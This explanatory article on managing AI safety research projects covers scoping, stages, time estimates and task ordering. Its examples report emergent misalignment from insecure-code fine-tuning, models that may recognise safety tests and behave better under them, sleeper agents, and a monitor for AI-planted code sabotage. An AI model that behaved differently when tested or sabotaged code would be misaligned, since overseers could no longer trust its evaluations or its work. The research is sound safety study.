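# Managing AI safety research projects: scope, milestones and when to stop

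## What a safety research project is and who manages it

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Most of it happens in projects, in which a small group works on one question for a few months with a limited computing budget and produces a paper, a tool or an internal report. A project usually belongs to a research agenda, a longer programme of related questions that may occupy an organization for years. Managing a project means setting its question and budget, tracking its progress, and deciding when it should stop or change direction.

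The manager is often an experienced researcher with other work. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez of the AI company Anthropic notes that many supervisors oversee several projects at once or work full-time on their own projects.

Safety research projects are usually similar in size and length to those at LASR Labs, a research programme in London, where teams of three or four people work with a supervisor for 13 weeks. They spend the first week assessing possible projects and the other twelve producing a paper. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship and gives fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 in total.

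### An example: emergent misalignment

In October 2024 a group around Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had just submitted a paper on whether language models can describe behaviour they learned in training. The paper was good enough to publish, but the group decided to strengthen it with more experiments, and one member went back to a backlog of failed ones. One of these was to fine-tune a model (train a finished model further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code, and then ask the model whether its code was insecure. The first attempt had ended when OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the training data.

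The second attempt produced a working model. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, the researcher says he asked it, more or less on a whim, how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself far lower than the original model had. A colleague, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested checking whether the model really was misaligned. It refused a request for dangerous instructions, but when they asked for its thoughts on humans and AIs, it gave a plainly hostile answer after some tries.

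The group's question was now whether training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. Their paper was out by 25 February 2025, when the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted its abstract on his blog. A later version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Eight of the nine authors came from nonprofits, universities and a British government institute, and the other had no affiliation.

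### Where projects run, and who decides

Inside AI companies, projects tend to grow out of a senior researcher's existing work. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, a notice for visiting researchers, says that most applicants will work with one or two mentors, the experienced researchers who supervise a project's content, on something within the mentor's current line of research. The listed mentors are mostly researchers and engineers, with one technical program manager, a coordinating role common in software firms. Anthropic's fellows have more say in their projects. They choose among ideas that mentors pitch and shape the project with the mentor.

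Government institutes both supervise and fund research. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supervise teams at LASR. The institute also funds work elsewhere, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from a scheme to which it and its partners have committed £27 million. Such a funder decides which projects begin and leaves most daily decisions to the grant recipients.

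University researchers often write the research question before they have a team to answer it. SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, lists 137 projects in its spring 2026 catalogue, *Research Projects*. In one of them, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, propose to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Anyone who joins takes on that question and much of the project's scope, meaning the claims it is meant to support and the resources it may use.

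Fellowships divide authority further. The largest, MATS, brought together 120 fellows and 100 mentors this summer, according to its *Summer 2026*. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow from early 2026 compares the programme to a broker between independent parties, since the mentors have full-time jobs elsewhere and are no more part of MATS than the fellows are. The mentor judges the science, while the programme controls the calendar and much of the money and employs research managers to help fellows with planning and accountability. At Pivotal Research, a nine-week fellowship in London, each fellow meets weekly with the mentor and gets separate weekly support from a research manager.

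Independent groups have nobody above them managing their work. In *How we spent our first two weeks*, one such group describes reading existing agendas, thinking up its own proposals and running quick trials of the promising ones. Members pointed out when the group had broken its own principles or fallen behind its goals.

In any of these settings, how supervisor and researcher divide responsibility depends on the researcher's experience. Perez gives rough weights for what he looks for in a collaborator: 70% for getting ideas to work quickly, 20% for driving the project's direction, and the rest for communication and teamwork. For beginners he puts even more weight on execution, because he has often scoped the project himself. A first-time researcher may therefore have a lot of freedom in day-to-day experiments but almost no say in the research question.

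Some projects involve no experiments. MATS also takes fellows in mathematics and formal philosophy, whose output may be a proof or a conceptual paper, and it expects many of them to keep refining their results after the programme ends. Nearly all the published advice on running projects concerns experimental work on language models, and it fits theoretical projects less well.

### The stages of a project

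The most widely taught description of how a project unfolds is Neel Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), which divides research into four stages, each with its own aim. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models. Perez uses three modes, which correspond roughly to Nanda's stages as follows.

| Nanda's stage | Aim | Closest mode in Perez |
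|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose a problem | Exploratory |
| Exploration | Gain information about the problem | Exploratory |
| Understanding | Test specific hypotheses until the evidence convinces you | Execution |
| Distillation | Reduce the findings to a few rigorous claims and communicate them | Writing |

Ideation can take a long search, or no time at all if a mentor supplies the problem. Nanda advises newcomers to rely on a mentor at this stage. In exploration, the researcher runs many small experiments and looks at the data in different ways, without a claim to defend yet. Understanding begins once the researcher can write down hypotheses and has some idea of what evidence would count for or against them. Distillation requires stronger evidence than understanding, because the evidence has to persuade a sceptical outsider.

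The schemes match least closely in the middle of a project. Perez puts the exploratory phase at the start, with prototypes that take a day or less, and says execution fills the vast majority of the project. He recommends experiments short enough to run overnight, about 16 hours at most, so that each morning the team has a result and can decide what to do next. Nanda defines exploration by what the team knows, so a team that runs experiments every night for a month is still exploring if it has no hypothesis yet.

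Perez and Nanda agree more closely about how much time to leave for writing the paper. Perez allows two to four weeks or more, partly because writing reveals which experiments are missing. Nanda tells his fellows to start writing a month before a conference deadline. A LASR team that followed Nanda's advice would have about eight of its twelve weeks for everything else.

Nanda thinks junior researchers who get stuck early believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They expect to have a goal, a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad when they have none. In his example, a project starts from the question "what changes in a language model when developers train it to chat?" No single test can answer that, but weeks later the project may arrive at a question that one test can answer, such as whether the model stores a summary of the user's request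 at the marker that closes the user's turn. A supervisor who demands a hypothesis in the second week may get one, but it will probably be a guess that the researcher then feels obliged to defend.

Still, Nanda wants researchers in exploration to ask constantly whether they are learning enough for the time they spend, and to change something if they are not. It is much less clear how long exploration should last. The MATS fellow's team spent about five of its twelve weeks on it, while most other teams, as far as the fellow could tell, took two weeks or less. The stages also do not run in strict order. A team that finds during writing that a result does not hold up may go back to understanding or even to exploration, which Nanda regards as normal.

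### Why engineering plans transfer badly

A researcher who has run four of ten planned experiments can't say the project is 40% done, because the results can change which experiments are worth running. If the fourth shows that the effect does not exist, the remaining six lose their purpose, and the project either ends or starts again. By comparison, a contractor who has finished four of ten identical floors is roughly 40% of the way through that part of the building, because the drawings fix what the other six will be. Software teams revise their plans more freely than contractors, but they usually know what the program should do and can test whether it does it.

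That fourth experiment may still have been worth running, but Perez goes a little too far in telling collaborators that every experiment is a win as long as they are learning from it. When OpenAI's service rejected the insecure-code data, the researchers learned nothing about the model, because the experiment never ran. A failure caused by a bug or a half-hearted attempt is no more informative. A commenter on Perez's post objected that failing to get one deep learning idea working teaches little that carries over to the next, and so argued for trying many different ideas quickly. Whoever manages the project has to find out why an experiment failed before counting it as progress.

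A project's goal can also change. Emergent misalignment began as an extra experiment for a paper about self-knowledge, and a manager who had held the team to that paper's outline would have ended the work too soon. Generalizing from this case is risky, though. Betley, Tan and colleagues call it "a coincidental discovery" in their conference slides, *Emergent Misalignment*, and the first-hand account lists the places where it could have failed. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect was very weak. The final wording of the question about humans and AIs drew a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. If the early wording had the same rate, a researcher who sampled ten answers would have had a 40% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Other teams have presumably come just as close to a discovery, noticed nothing, and so had nothing to publish.

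The team risked little by exploring for a month without a set direction, because it had already finished the paper on self-knowledge, which a leading conference later accepted. Having a completed paper to fall back on seems a sounder approach than trusting to luck.

Ordinary project management still works for the parts of a project that resemble engineering, such as building a test harness or a data pipeline. Conferences, fellowships and company releases also impose deadlines, although Perez calls the absence of deadlines a luxury of research compared with product work.

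### What kinds of evidence exist

Most of what is known about running these projects comes from researchers describing their own. Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers when he set out his stages, and he warns that they reflect his experience and may not generalize. Perez restricts his advice to highly experimental work on language models and excludes interpretability, which is Nanda's field. They arrived at similar outlines despite working in different areas, which is modest evidence in the outline's favour. Neither reports how many projects followed the outline and failed, so there is no way to tell how much difference it makes.

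Programmes that give the same advice may have taken it from the same few posts, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. LASR refers its applicants to Perez's tips for an account of research ability. MAIA's *Week 8*, part of a course by a student group at MIT, teaches exploration, hypothesis-testing and distillation as the stages of a project and recommends further reading by both men.

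The programmes also publish figures on what their alumni achieve. Anthropic says that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship, and LASR says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Both figures come from recruitment notices and lack a comparison group, and people able to win a place might have done well anyway. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the results, cautions that respondents chose to take part, that successful alumni are heavily overrepresented, and that respondents' views on what MATS did for them are "not a controlled estimate".

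Accounts of failure are rarer. In *Lessons from an ambitious alignment program*, an organizer reports that 298 people signed up for a programme of up to five weeks and about 15 took part. He blames fixable mistakes, including starting two weeks late and promising personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, though this is one person's opinion of his own work.

Researchers in the field apply stricter methods to other questions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on systematic interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, many with scientists at leading AI companies, though its subject is automation. In a recent experiment, Anthropic compared safety methods devised by AI agents with ideas from experienced researchers. The comparison gives managers some evidence about where good ideas may come from, but it did not examine how to run a team.

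No controlled comparison of management practices in AI safety research appears to exist, and one would be hard to carry out. If half of all teams normally publish and a new practice raised that share to 65%, which would be a large effect, a trial would need about 170 teams with the practice and 170 without it to detect the difference (at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level). The largest MATS cohort so far had 120 fellows.

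## Choosing the size and question of a project

The scope of a project is the question the team will answer, the claims it hopes to support, and the people, time and computing it may use. It is easy to confuse with a topic, an agenda or a deliverable. A topic, such as deception in language models, is an area of interest that no single result could settle. A research agenda is broad enough to supply many projects. A deliverable is what the team hands over at the end, usually a paper, a dataset or software. Two teams with very different scopes can promise the same deliverable, and a team can deliver its paper on time without having answered its question.

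### From a topic to a scope

One example topic is whether language models can detect when someone is testing them. Companies rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and the results would be misleading if the model behaved well only during tests. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Saying that a model "knows" it is being tested could mean that it can tell a test from ordinary use, or that it also acts differently when it thinks it is in a test. A team with twelve weeks should probably study only one of these. Suppose it picks recognition and asks whether a model can tell a transcript of a safety test from a transcript of an ordinary conversation. Sorting transcripts is a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for what the model would notice in real use. The team uses one openly available model and 400 transcripts, half of each kind.

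A project needs a claim that could turn out false. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, which passes on advice from Dane Sherburn, a former MATS fellow, suggests imagining the possible results and checking whether any would change your mind. The claim "Models have some awareness of tests" does badly on this check because almost any score above 50% would seem to confirm it.

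A baseline makes the claim more precise. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends baselines partly because complicated methods often do worse than simple ones. The simplest baseline here is a program that only counts words. If safety tests use stock phrases, such a program might sort 70% of the transcripts correctly, and a model that scored 72% could be relying on the same phrases. So the team claims that the model will beat the word counter by at least ten percentage points. With 400 transcripts, the margin of error on a gap between 70% and 80% is roughly six points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point gap. With 100 transcripts, the margin is about twelve points, which is too large.

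| Part of the scope | The team's choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Can this model tell transcripts of safety tests from ordinary conversations? |
| Claim that could be false | The model sorts them correctly at least 10 percentage points more often than the baseline |
| Baseline | A program that counts words |
| Smallest publishable result | The comparison for one model on 400 transcripts, whichever way it comes out |
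| People, time and computing | Three people, twelve weeks, $5,000 |
| Left out | Whether the model behaves differently under test; other models; the model's internal activity; ways to disguise a test |

If the team writes down the exclusions, it can refer to them when somebody proposes adding a second model in week five. The list also shows that the project leaves out what is arguably the more important question, whether the model behaves differently under test. A team that had started from the danger might well have chosen that question.

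### Starting from a quick test

In *How I select alignment research projects*, a conversation with Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, Perez says he chooses projects in two ways. He works "top-down" when he starts with a problem and looks for an approach, and "bottom-up" when he follows a promising result and figures out its use during the project or afterwards.

His example of the bottom-up approach concerns test awareness. He woke up with an idea for a question to put to a model, tried it, and got an interesting answer. He had not spent half a day reading about the subject, though he knew that other researchers cared about it. He loses a few hours at most when such an idea fails. If it works, he writes up a day's experiments with a short motivation, sends the document to colleagues, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue. He argues for this approach on the grounds that people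 struggle to judge a research direction in the abstract, because so much of its value depends on the details. He thinks it works best just after a more capable model appears, when nobody has tried many of the easy things.

A quick test can also change the method of a project whose topic is already fixed. Perez was paying contractors to write questions to test whether models say they want power, and each round took about a week. He suspected that a language model could write the questions itself. He had working tests by the end of a weekend, and the side project, which had taken 20% of his time, became his main one. Balesni suggested that topics are generally chosen top-down and methods bottom-up. Perez only partly agreed, because he had never ranked test awareness among the most important problems before he started experimenting with it.

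Before committing more time, he writes two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments. He says the most useful comment at that stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely. He is also wary of any project that needs a month of preparation before its first experiment. To check for duplication, he recommends a half-hour conversation with any group doing similar work. The group's approach almost always turns out to be different. If the group is working on the same problem and has made progress, he would join it or do something else.

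### Starting from a theory of change

The alternative is to begin with a theory of change, the chain of steps by which a result would make AI safer, and work back to a project. Sherburn's first heuristic is whether he can tell himself a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe. This takes longer than a day. *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals*, written by someone then at a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, allows at least two weeks for working out which research is most worth doing.

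Perez accepts that some choices need this kind of thought. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent about a week considering which "model organisms" to build, meaning models deliberately trained to have a dangerous flaw so that researchers can study it. They could not have learned from a quick experiment which flaw was worth demonstrating. That week of thought helped lead to their work on sleeper agents, models with hidden behaviour that survived safety training.

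Thinking first also has risks. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes three MATS fellows who spent their first week choosing a project, including a first day on strategies for coming up with good ones. Their choice was closer to an agenda than to a project, because they set out to find a general method of precisely defining intuitive concepts such as roundness, hoping it would also work for concepts like agency.

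A commenter under Perez's interview objected to his method much more strongly and wrote that others should not copy it. In the commenter's view, Perez works forward from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. The commenter argued that this should reliably produce publications, but that the projects would have almost no effect of their own because somebody else would probably have done similar work anyway.

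Perez replied that people who dislike his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He believes that some existing agendas are promising but short of people to carry them out, so a fast team could double the amount of good work on one. He conceded that anyone who finds those agendas unpromising should choose differently. He added that he also works backward from problems, as with sleeper agents. He guessed that the disagreement was partly about whether the field is shorter of ideas or of execution.

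The exchange settles little, because the commenter named no project that would have happened without Perez, and there is no way to check. Getting a result early also has some value. If another group would have reached it six months later, those six months could matter a great deal when the result is a fault in models that people already use. Still, the criticism is serious for researchers who test whatever their colleagues are discussing, since those colleagues are the most likely to run the same test.

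The two approaches lead to different projects on test awareness. Someone following Perez would spend a morning showing a model 20 transcripts and asking which came from tests. If the model got 17 right, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since coin tosses would do as well only about once in 800 attempts. The researcher would then have a result to show colleagues the same day. The natural next step is the project in the table, which takes the same measurement more carefully.

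Someone who starts from a theory of change begins with the harm, in this case a company releasing a dangerous model that passed its tests because it recognised them. The harm depends on the model's behaviour, so the question becomes whether the model misbehaves more often when researchers remove the signs that a scenario is a test. Answering this is a much bigger project. If the model misbehaves in 2% of obvious tests and 4% of disguised ones, the team needs about 1,100 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Somebody also has to write scenarios realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

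It is probably sensible to run the quick experiment first, then spend a few days on the theory of change before fixing the scope. A model must be able to recognise a test before that recognition can make it behave well, and the experiment checks this ability in a morning. A poor score would be weaker evidence than a good one, though, because a model might notice a test and still answer wrongly when asked about it.

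Perez thinks a purely bottom-up approach works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor supplies or checks the direction. But he has also seen many of them spend a month reading criticism of every idea until nothing seems worth trying, and he would rather they ran an experiment.

### Estimating how long it will take

A project's scope includes the time it will take, which people usually underestimate. The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979, and Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it on students with real work to finish in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994).

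In one study, 37 psychology students who were close to completing an honours thesis predicted when they would submit it. The 33 who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. The other four had still not finished two semesters later, so the average delay for the whole group was longer. When the students assumed that everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted 48.6 days, and fewer than half met even that date. Students who predicted a longer time generally took longer (a correlation of 0.77), so a manager can use a team's estimates to see which tasks are longer, even if every estimate is too short.

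In another of the studies, students thought aloud while making a prediction. Plans for finishing the work made up 71% of their thoughts, past experience 7%, and possible problems 3%. Buehler and colleagues also tested whether making people think about the past would help, using 123 students with a short computer assignment. Recalling earlier assignments alone made little difference. A third of the students also had to describe how they might finish this one at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, while students who had no such prompt predicted 5.5 and took 6.8.

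The exercise made students as likely to guess too long as too short, but it did not reduce the typical error, which was 1.9 days with the exercise and 1.8 without. This would help a director who plans ten projects at once, because the errors would partly cancel out, but it would help someone running a single project much less. Outside observers overestimated how long other people would take, so a mentor's guess is a useful check on a fellow's.

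Research tasks, unlike student assignments, often have no known form. In *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies*, Brauer (2021) followed two postdocs, four graduate students and two undergraduates who logged 559 tasks over nine months. The tasks took 1.7 times the expected hours on average, with a median of 1.4, and the group finished 53% of them in the planned week. Estimates were worst for coding and writing tasks, three of which took more than ten times as long as expected. The senior members were hardly better at estimating, and practice helped little. The group finished 47% of tasks on time in the first three months, 59% in the next three and 51% in the last three. The group was small and reported its own hours.

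Steinhardt is more hopeful. He breaks work into pieces of 20 minutes to two hours, estimates each one, and records the actual time in a daily log. When he has been practising, his estimates are off by about 30% on average, and a few are off by much more. He says others can improve within a few weeks. He gives only this summary figure for himself, but the size of the pieces may explain why he did better than Brauer's group, since more unexpected things can happen during a task meant to fill several days than during a one-hour task.

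A log of estimated and actual times is useful only if it changes the next estimate. *Evidence Based Scheduling* (2007), an essay on software planning, divides the estimated time by the actual time for every finished task and calls the result velocity. A researcher who estimates two hours for tasks that usually take four has a velocity of 0.5, and should allow four hours for the next task they estimate at two.

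Accurate estimates for single tasks can still add up to a plan that is too short. A task can save at most its estimated time, but it can take ten times longer than expected. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019) therefore models the ratio of actual to estimated time as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. In this model, half the tasks finish within the estimate, but a few very long ones raise the average. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the average is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or 1.65 times when σ is 1. Guszejnov (2019) adds up three such tasks in *Why projects go over time?*. If each has a median of one week, the plan allows three weeks, but the total has a median of 3.98 weeks and an average of 4.95.

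Suppose the team studying test awareness allows two weeks for the dataset, one for experiments, one for analysis and three for writing. At Brauer's average ratio, the seven weeks of planned work would take about twelve (7 × 1.7 ≈ 12), which is all the time the team has. Brauer measured working hours, so time lost to illness or waiting for feedback would add to that.

A quick test before planning, such as Perez's day of experiments, may also improve time estimates. *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026) analyses the logs of Kultrix, a small software studio in Ukraine whose estimates were unusually close to the actual times. The studio's head attributes this to the working prototype his developers build before they estimate. This is one manager's explanation, but it is plausible.

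AI tools make estimation harder, partly because people misjudge how much time the tools save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, but the tools increased it by 19%, so the tasks took about 56% longer than expected (1.19 ÷ 0.76; *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). Current tools are much better. At Kultrix, where tasks averaged 5.6 hours overall, those with access to a language model took about half an hour less. But even after the trial, its developers believed AI had saved them 20%, which is a good reason to keep a log rather than trust memory.

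### Small first projects

Bad estimates do less damage to a short project. At Brauer's ratio, a two-week project overruns by about a week and a half, and a six-month project by more than four months. A researcher who finishes a small project also goes through writing and outside criticism once before attempting a larger one. The LamaLab research group's handbook, *Designing research projects*, says a PhD student's first project should resemble a second master's thesis, with a clear scope and results the student can publish quickly. The advice to start small is based on experience and common sense.

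Researchers should keep a project small by narrowing its question, not by working fewer hours a week. Perez estimates that a first-time researcher who gives a project 20 hours a week contributes almost nothing, because reading, meetings and learning the code use up the time. At 30 hours, perhaps ten go into real progress. For the same reason, he advises beginners against splitting their time between projects.

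Some questions have no useful small version. Perez's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He guesses that OpenAI's team needed many months of work before its first experiment, and thinks the idea may have been good enough to justify that work. A small experiment can also miss a real effect. A team studying emergent misalignment might have concluded that there was nothing to find if it had saved money by training on a third of the examples.

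A negative result from a small study is especially hard to use. Steinhardt observes that a failed experiment may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, so it provides little evidence about the idea unless the researcher knows why it failed. In the project on test awareness, cutting the dataset from 400 transcripts to 100 would save some work, but the team could not then tell a ten-point advantage from chance. If the team cannot produce 400 transcripts, it should choose another question.

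## Testing the riskiest parts first

A team that needs 400 transcripts should find out in its first few days whether it can get them. Many teams would start with something else, because they prefer work they already know how to do. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt says he used to finish the easy parts of a project first, then reach the hard part and run into an obstacle that forced him to abandon the whole plan. For instance, he might make sure that an algorithm had the statistical properties he wanted, then realize that it was too inflexible for realistic use. Most of the earlier work was wasted, because he couldn't swap in a different hard part and keep the rest.

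Steinhardt recommends ordering the parts of a project by how much information they give per unit of time, which favours tasks that are likely to fail and tasks that are short. This differs from starting with the hardest part, since a task can be hard because it is likely to fail or because it takes a long time. He compares a long, tricky calculation, of a kind the researcher has done many times, with a shorter task that is new to the researcher. He would do the new task first. The calculation will almost certainly succeed, so doing it first reveals little, and if the new task then fails, several days of work are lost.

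Testing the riskiest part first is sometimes the same as starting with the easiest part. If every part has an 80% chance of success, for example, the quickest should come first, though Steinhardt considers that situation rare.

### Working out the order

In Steinhardt's main example, a project succeeds only if two tasks both succeed. One takes half an hour and has a 90% chance of success. The other takes four hours and has a 40% chance.

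Suppose the researcher learns whether a task has failed only after finishing it. Starting with the half-hour task gives a 10% chance of avoiding four hours of work, which saves 24 minutes on average (0.1 × 240). Starting with the four-hour task gives a 60% chance of avoiding half an hour, which saves 18 minutes on average (0.6 × 30). The half-hour task should go first, but the difference is small. If the long task took two hours, or the short one had a 95% chance of success, starting with the short task would save only 12 minutes, and the long one should go first.

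Now suppose, as Steinhardt does, that a fatal problem can turn up at any moment, and that the chance of hitting one in the next minute stays the same however long the researcher has been working (a Poisson process). If problems arrive at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of working for t hours without meeting one is e^(−λt). A task of length T therefore succeeds with probability p = e^(−λT), which gives λ = −ln(p)/T. This rate is about 0.21 per hour for the half-hour task and 0.23 for the four-hour task, so the order reverses and the four-hour task goes first. Half of its failures come within about an hour and a half, so trying it takes much less than four hours on average.

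The first assumption fits a training run that researchers evaluate only at the end, or a dataset that contractors deliver in one batch. The assumption of a constant failure rate fits debugging, or collecting transcripts one at a time, where problems can appear on any day. Many tasks fall in between. For example, a training run may crash in its first ten minutes, but if it doesn't, researchers may learn nothing more until it ends. Steinhardt expects both assumptions to be somewhat wrong in practice.

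Steinhardt prefers the failure rate partly because it works for any number of tasks. You calculate it for each one and sort. Sorting can also work for expected savings, although he thinks comparing them would mean checking every possible order, of which five tasks have 120. If the tasks are independent and failure shows only at the end, sorting them by the chance of failure divided by the length, (1 − p)/T, always gives the best order. The table applies both formulas to the example above and to a second pair, the familiar calculation and the new task, using Steinhardt's numbers for the second pair. Within each pair, the task with the higher figure goes first.

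| Task | Chance of success | Hours | Failure shows only at the end: (1 − p)/T | Failure can show at any time: −ln(p)/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour task | 90% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Four-hour task | 40% | 4 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Familiar calculation | 90% | 12 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| New task | 65% | 2 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

### How much time this saves

For the first pair, the order hardly matters. If failure shows only at the end, the better order takes 246 minutes on average and the worse one 252. If failure can show at any time, the averages are 169 and 170 minutes. Learning about failure early saves well over an hour, while choosing the right order saves at most six minutes. For the second pair, the order matters much more. If failure shows only at the end, starting with the new task cuts the average from 13.8 hours to 9.8.

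Steinhardt estimates that sorting tasks by failure rate makes a researcher two to three times as efficient. Both of his examples show much smaller gains, about 1.4 times in the second, though the gain could be larger for a project with more parts. He warns that he made up the numbers and that nobody can estimate such probabilities well. In his own work, he only sorts tasks into rough bands by how likely they are to succeed.

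His evidence for the whole approach is his own record. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), he reported that he had made little progress for more than a year before adopting the approach, and had since completed a project every four months on average. He acknowledged that other changes helped, without saying what they were, but still expected his ideas to at least double the productivity of readers who didn't already work this way. This is one person's testimony, and researchers often do better after a very bad year, whatever they change.

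### Finding out before finishing

Steinhardt expects a much larger gain from de-risking, which means looking for a low-effort way to become confident that a task is feasible before doing it in full. He would do this for every part of a project, as far as possible, before carrying any of them out. One of his examples is a project that needs a large dataset and a model trained on it. Before downloading all the data, converting it to a usable format and combining it with other sources, the researcher can download a few thousand examples, read some of them and compute a few statistics. If the data are unsuitable, the researcher still has time to try another dataset, or to try four and conclude that no suitable one exists.

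Another option is to start with placeholder data. *Velocity in Research*, a lecture for Stanford students by Liu and Gillespie, describes a project to modify a model that links images, sound and text so that it takes two video frames instead of a single image. The team plans to download videos, extract the frames, change the model and retrain it. Two weeks later they are still downloading. Liu and Gillespie would change the model first and feed it blank frames, then try two real frames from one video, and collect the rest afterwards. Placeholder data also lets different people work on all the steps at once. However, blank frames can only show that the modified model runs. The team wants to know whether a second frame improves the model, so their next step should probably be to use a few hundred real videos rather than the full collection.

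Steinhardt also recommends measuring a ceiling, the best performance a system could reach. The researcher builds a prototype in which one difficult component is a "cheating" version that uses information the real one won't have. Suppose a team wants to catch an AI system that plants sabotage in the code it writes. One component will pick out suspicious lines, and a language model will judge whether they are malicious. The first component is hard to build, but the team planted the sabotage in its test cases and can give the judge the right lines. If the judge still catches only 50% of the sabotage, picking the lines better won't get the system past 50%.

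A baseline gives the lower end of the range. If the judge catches 45% when it sees all the code and the ceiling is about 50%, building the new component could add only about five percentage points, which would hardly justify two months of work. With a ceiling of 90%, the work looks worthwhile. Steinhardt cautions that cheating on the component the team doubts most may be counterproductive. If the main doubt is whether anything can find the right lines, the team should build that part first and cheat on everything else.

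In the project on test awareness, a baseline could show within two days that the plan needs to change. The team collects 80 transcripts, fits the word counter to half of them and tests it on the other half. If the word counter sorts 38 of those 40 correctly, even a perfect model would beat it by only five percentage points, but the team has claimed a gap of ten. The team then needs less obvious transcripts or a different claim. A low score is less informative, because the word counter may improve with more training transcripts. Either way, the team learns how long it takes to collect 80 transcripts, and so whether collecting 400 is realistic.

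Brute force, which is slow but easy to write, serves a similar purpose. To find which sentence in a 50-sentence prompt makes a model refuse a request, a researcher can delete each sentence in turn and rerun the prompt. If the results show that the question is worth pursuing at scale, the researcher can write a faster method and check its answers against the slow one's. Steinhardt is less sure about when to build tools such as scripts that automate repeated work. Building them early speeds up all later work, but a researcher who waits has a better idea of what the tools need to do.

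De-risking also works for mathematical projects. Before trying to prove a claim, Steinhardt runs simulations to check whether it is true. He also looks for counterexamples to the intermediate steps. If one of those steps is false, the claim may still be true, but the planned proof won't work.

### A ladder of cheap tests

Perez credits Steinhardt's essay with the idea behind much of his own advice. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he says that a researcher working with language models can sometimes answer a question with a single message from a phone, and that careful choice of tests can yield ten times as much information per hour, or more. Like Steinhardt's figures, this is an estimate from experience. When Perez wants to get a model to do something, he tries these methods in order and skips one only for a very strong reason:

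1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in an ordinary chat window, and rewrite the prompt to prevent the mistakes that appear.
2. Add between one and ten examples of ideal answers to the prompt, which researchers call few-shot prompting.
3. Find a larger set of examples with correct answers, and put as many of them into the prompt as possible.
4. Use best-of-N sampling, in which the model answers the same request N times and a second model picks the best answer. Perez considers 8 answers acceptable and 100 great.
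5. Fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. This can take some trial and error with settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step.
6. Use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Perez treats this as a last resort because it is slow, needs more computing and requires more complicated code.

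This differs from the easiest-first habit that Steinhardt gave up, because only one of Perez's methods has to work, while all of Steinhardt's tasks have to succeed. When one success is enough, an early one saves the time the remaining methods would have taken, so the method with the best chance of success per hour should go first. Suppose prompting takes two hours and has a 30% chance of working, while reinforcement learning takes 200 hours and has a 60% chance. Starting with prompting takes 142 hours on average (2 + 0.7 × 200), and starting with reinforcement learning takes just over 200.

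Some questions do justify skipping steps. "Emergent Misalignment" examines what fine-tuning does to a model, which researchers couldn't have studied by chatting with an ordinary one.

Best-of-N sampling, the fourth method, can also de-risk reinforcement learning, the sixth. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the reward function scores highly, including things nobody intended. If the function mistakenly gives long answers higher scores, the model will learn to write needlessly long answers. A researcher who samples 100 answers and reads the highest-scoring ones can spot this the same afternoon, without training anything. Perez adds that best-of-N often achieves rewards as high as reinforcement learning does, in which case the researcher may not need the training.

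His overnight limit of about 16 hours applies to experiments a team runs often. A 30-hour run that starts at 5 p.m. on Monday ends late Tuesday night, so the team gets about half as many results over the project.

To shorten a run, Perez suggests using a smaller model or storing the model's numbers less precisely (quantization). For fine-tuning, he suggests LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The researcher can also shorten the prompts and answers, or test on 1,000 examples, or even 300, instead of a full test set. Perez wouldn't normally go below 300. With 300 examples, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, compared with three for 1,000. That is precise enough for a team looking for a 15-point improvement, but the team could easily miss a five-point one.

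### Trying many approaches instead

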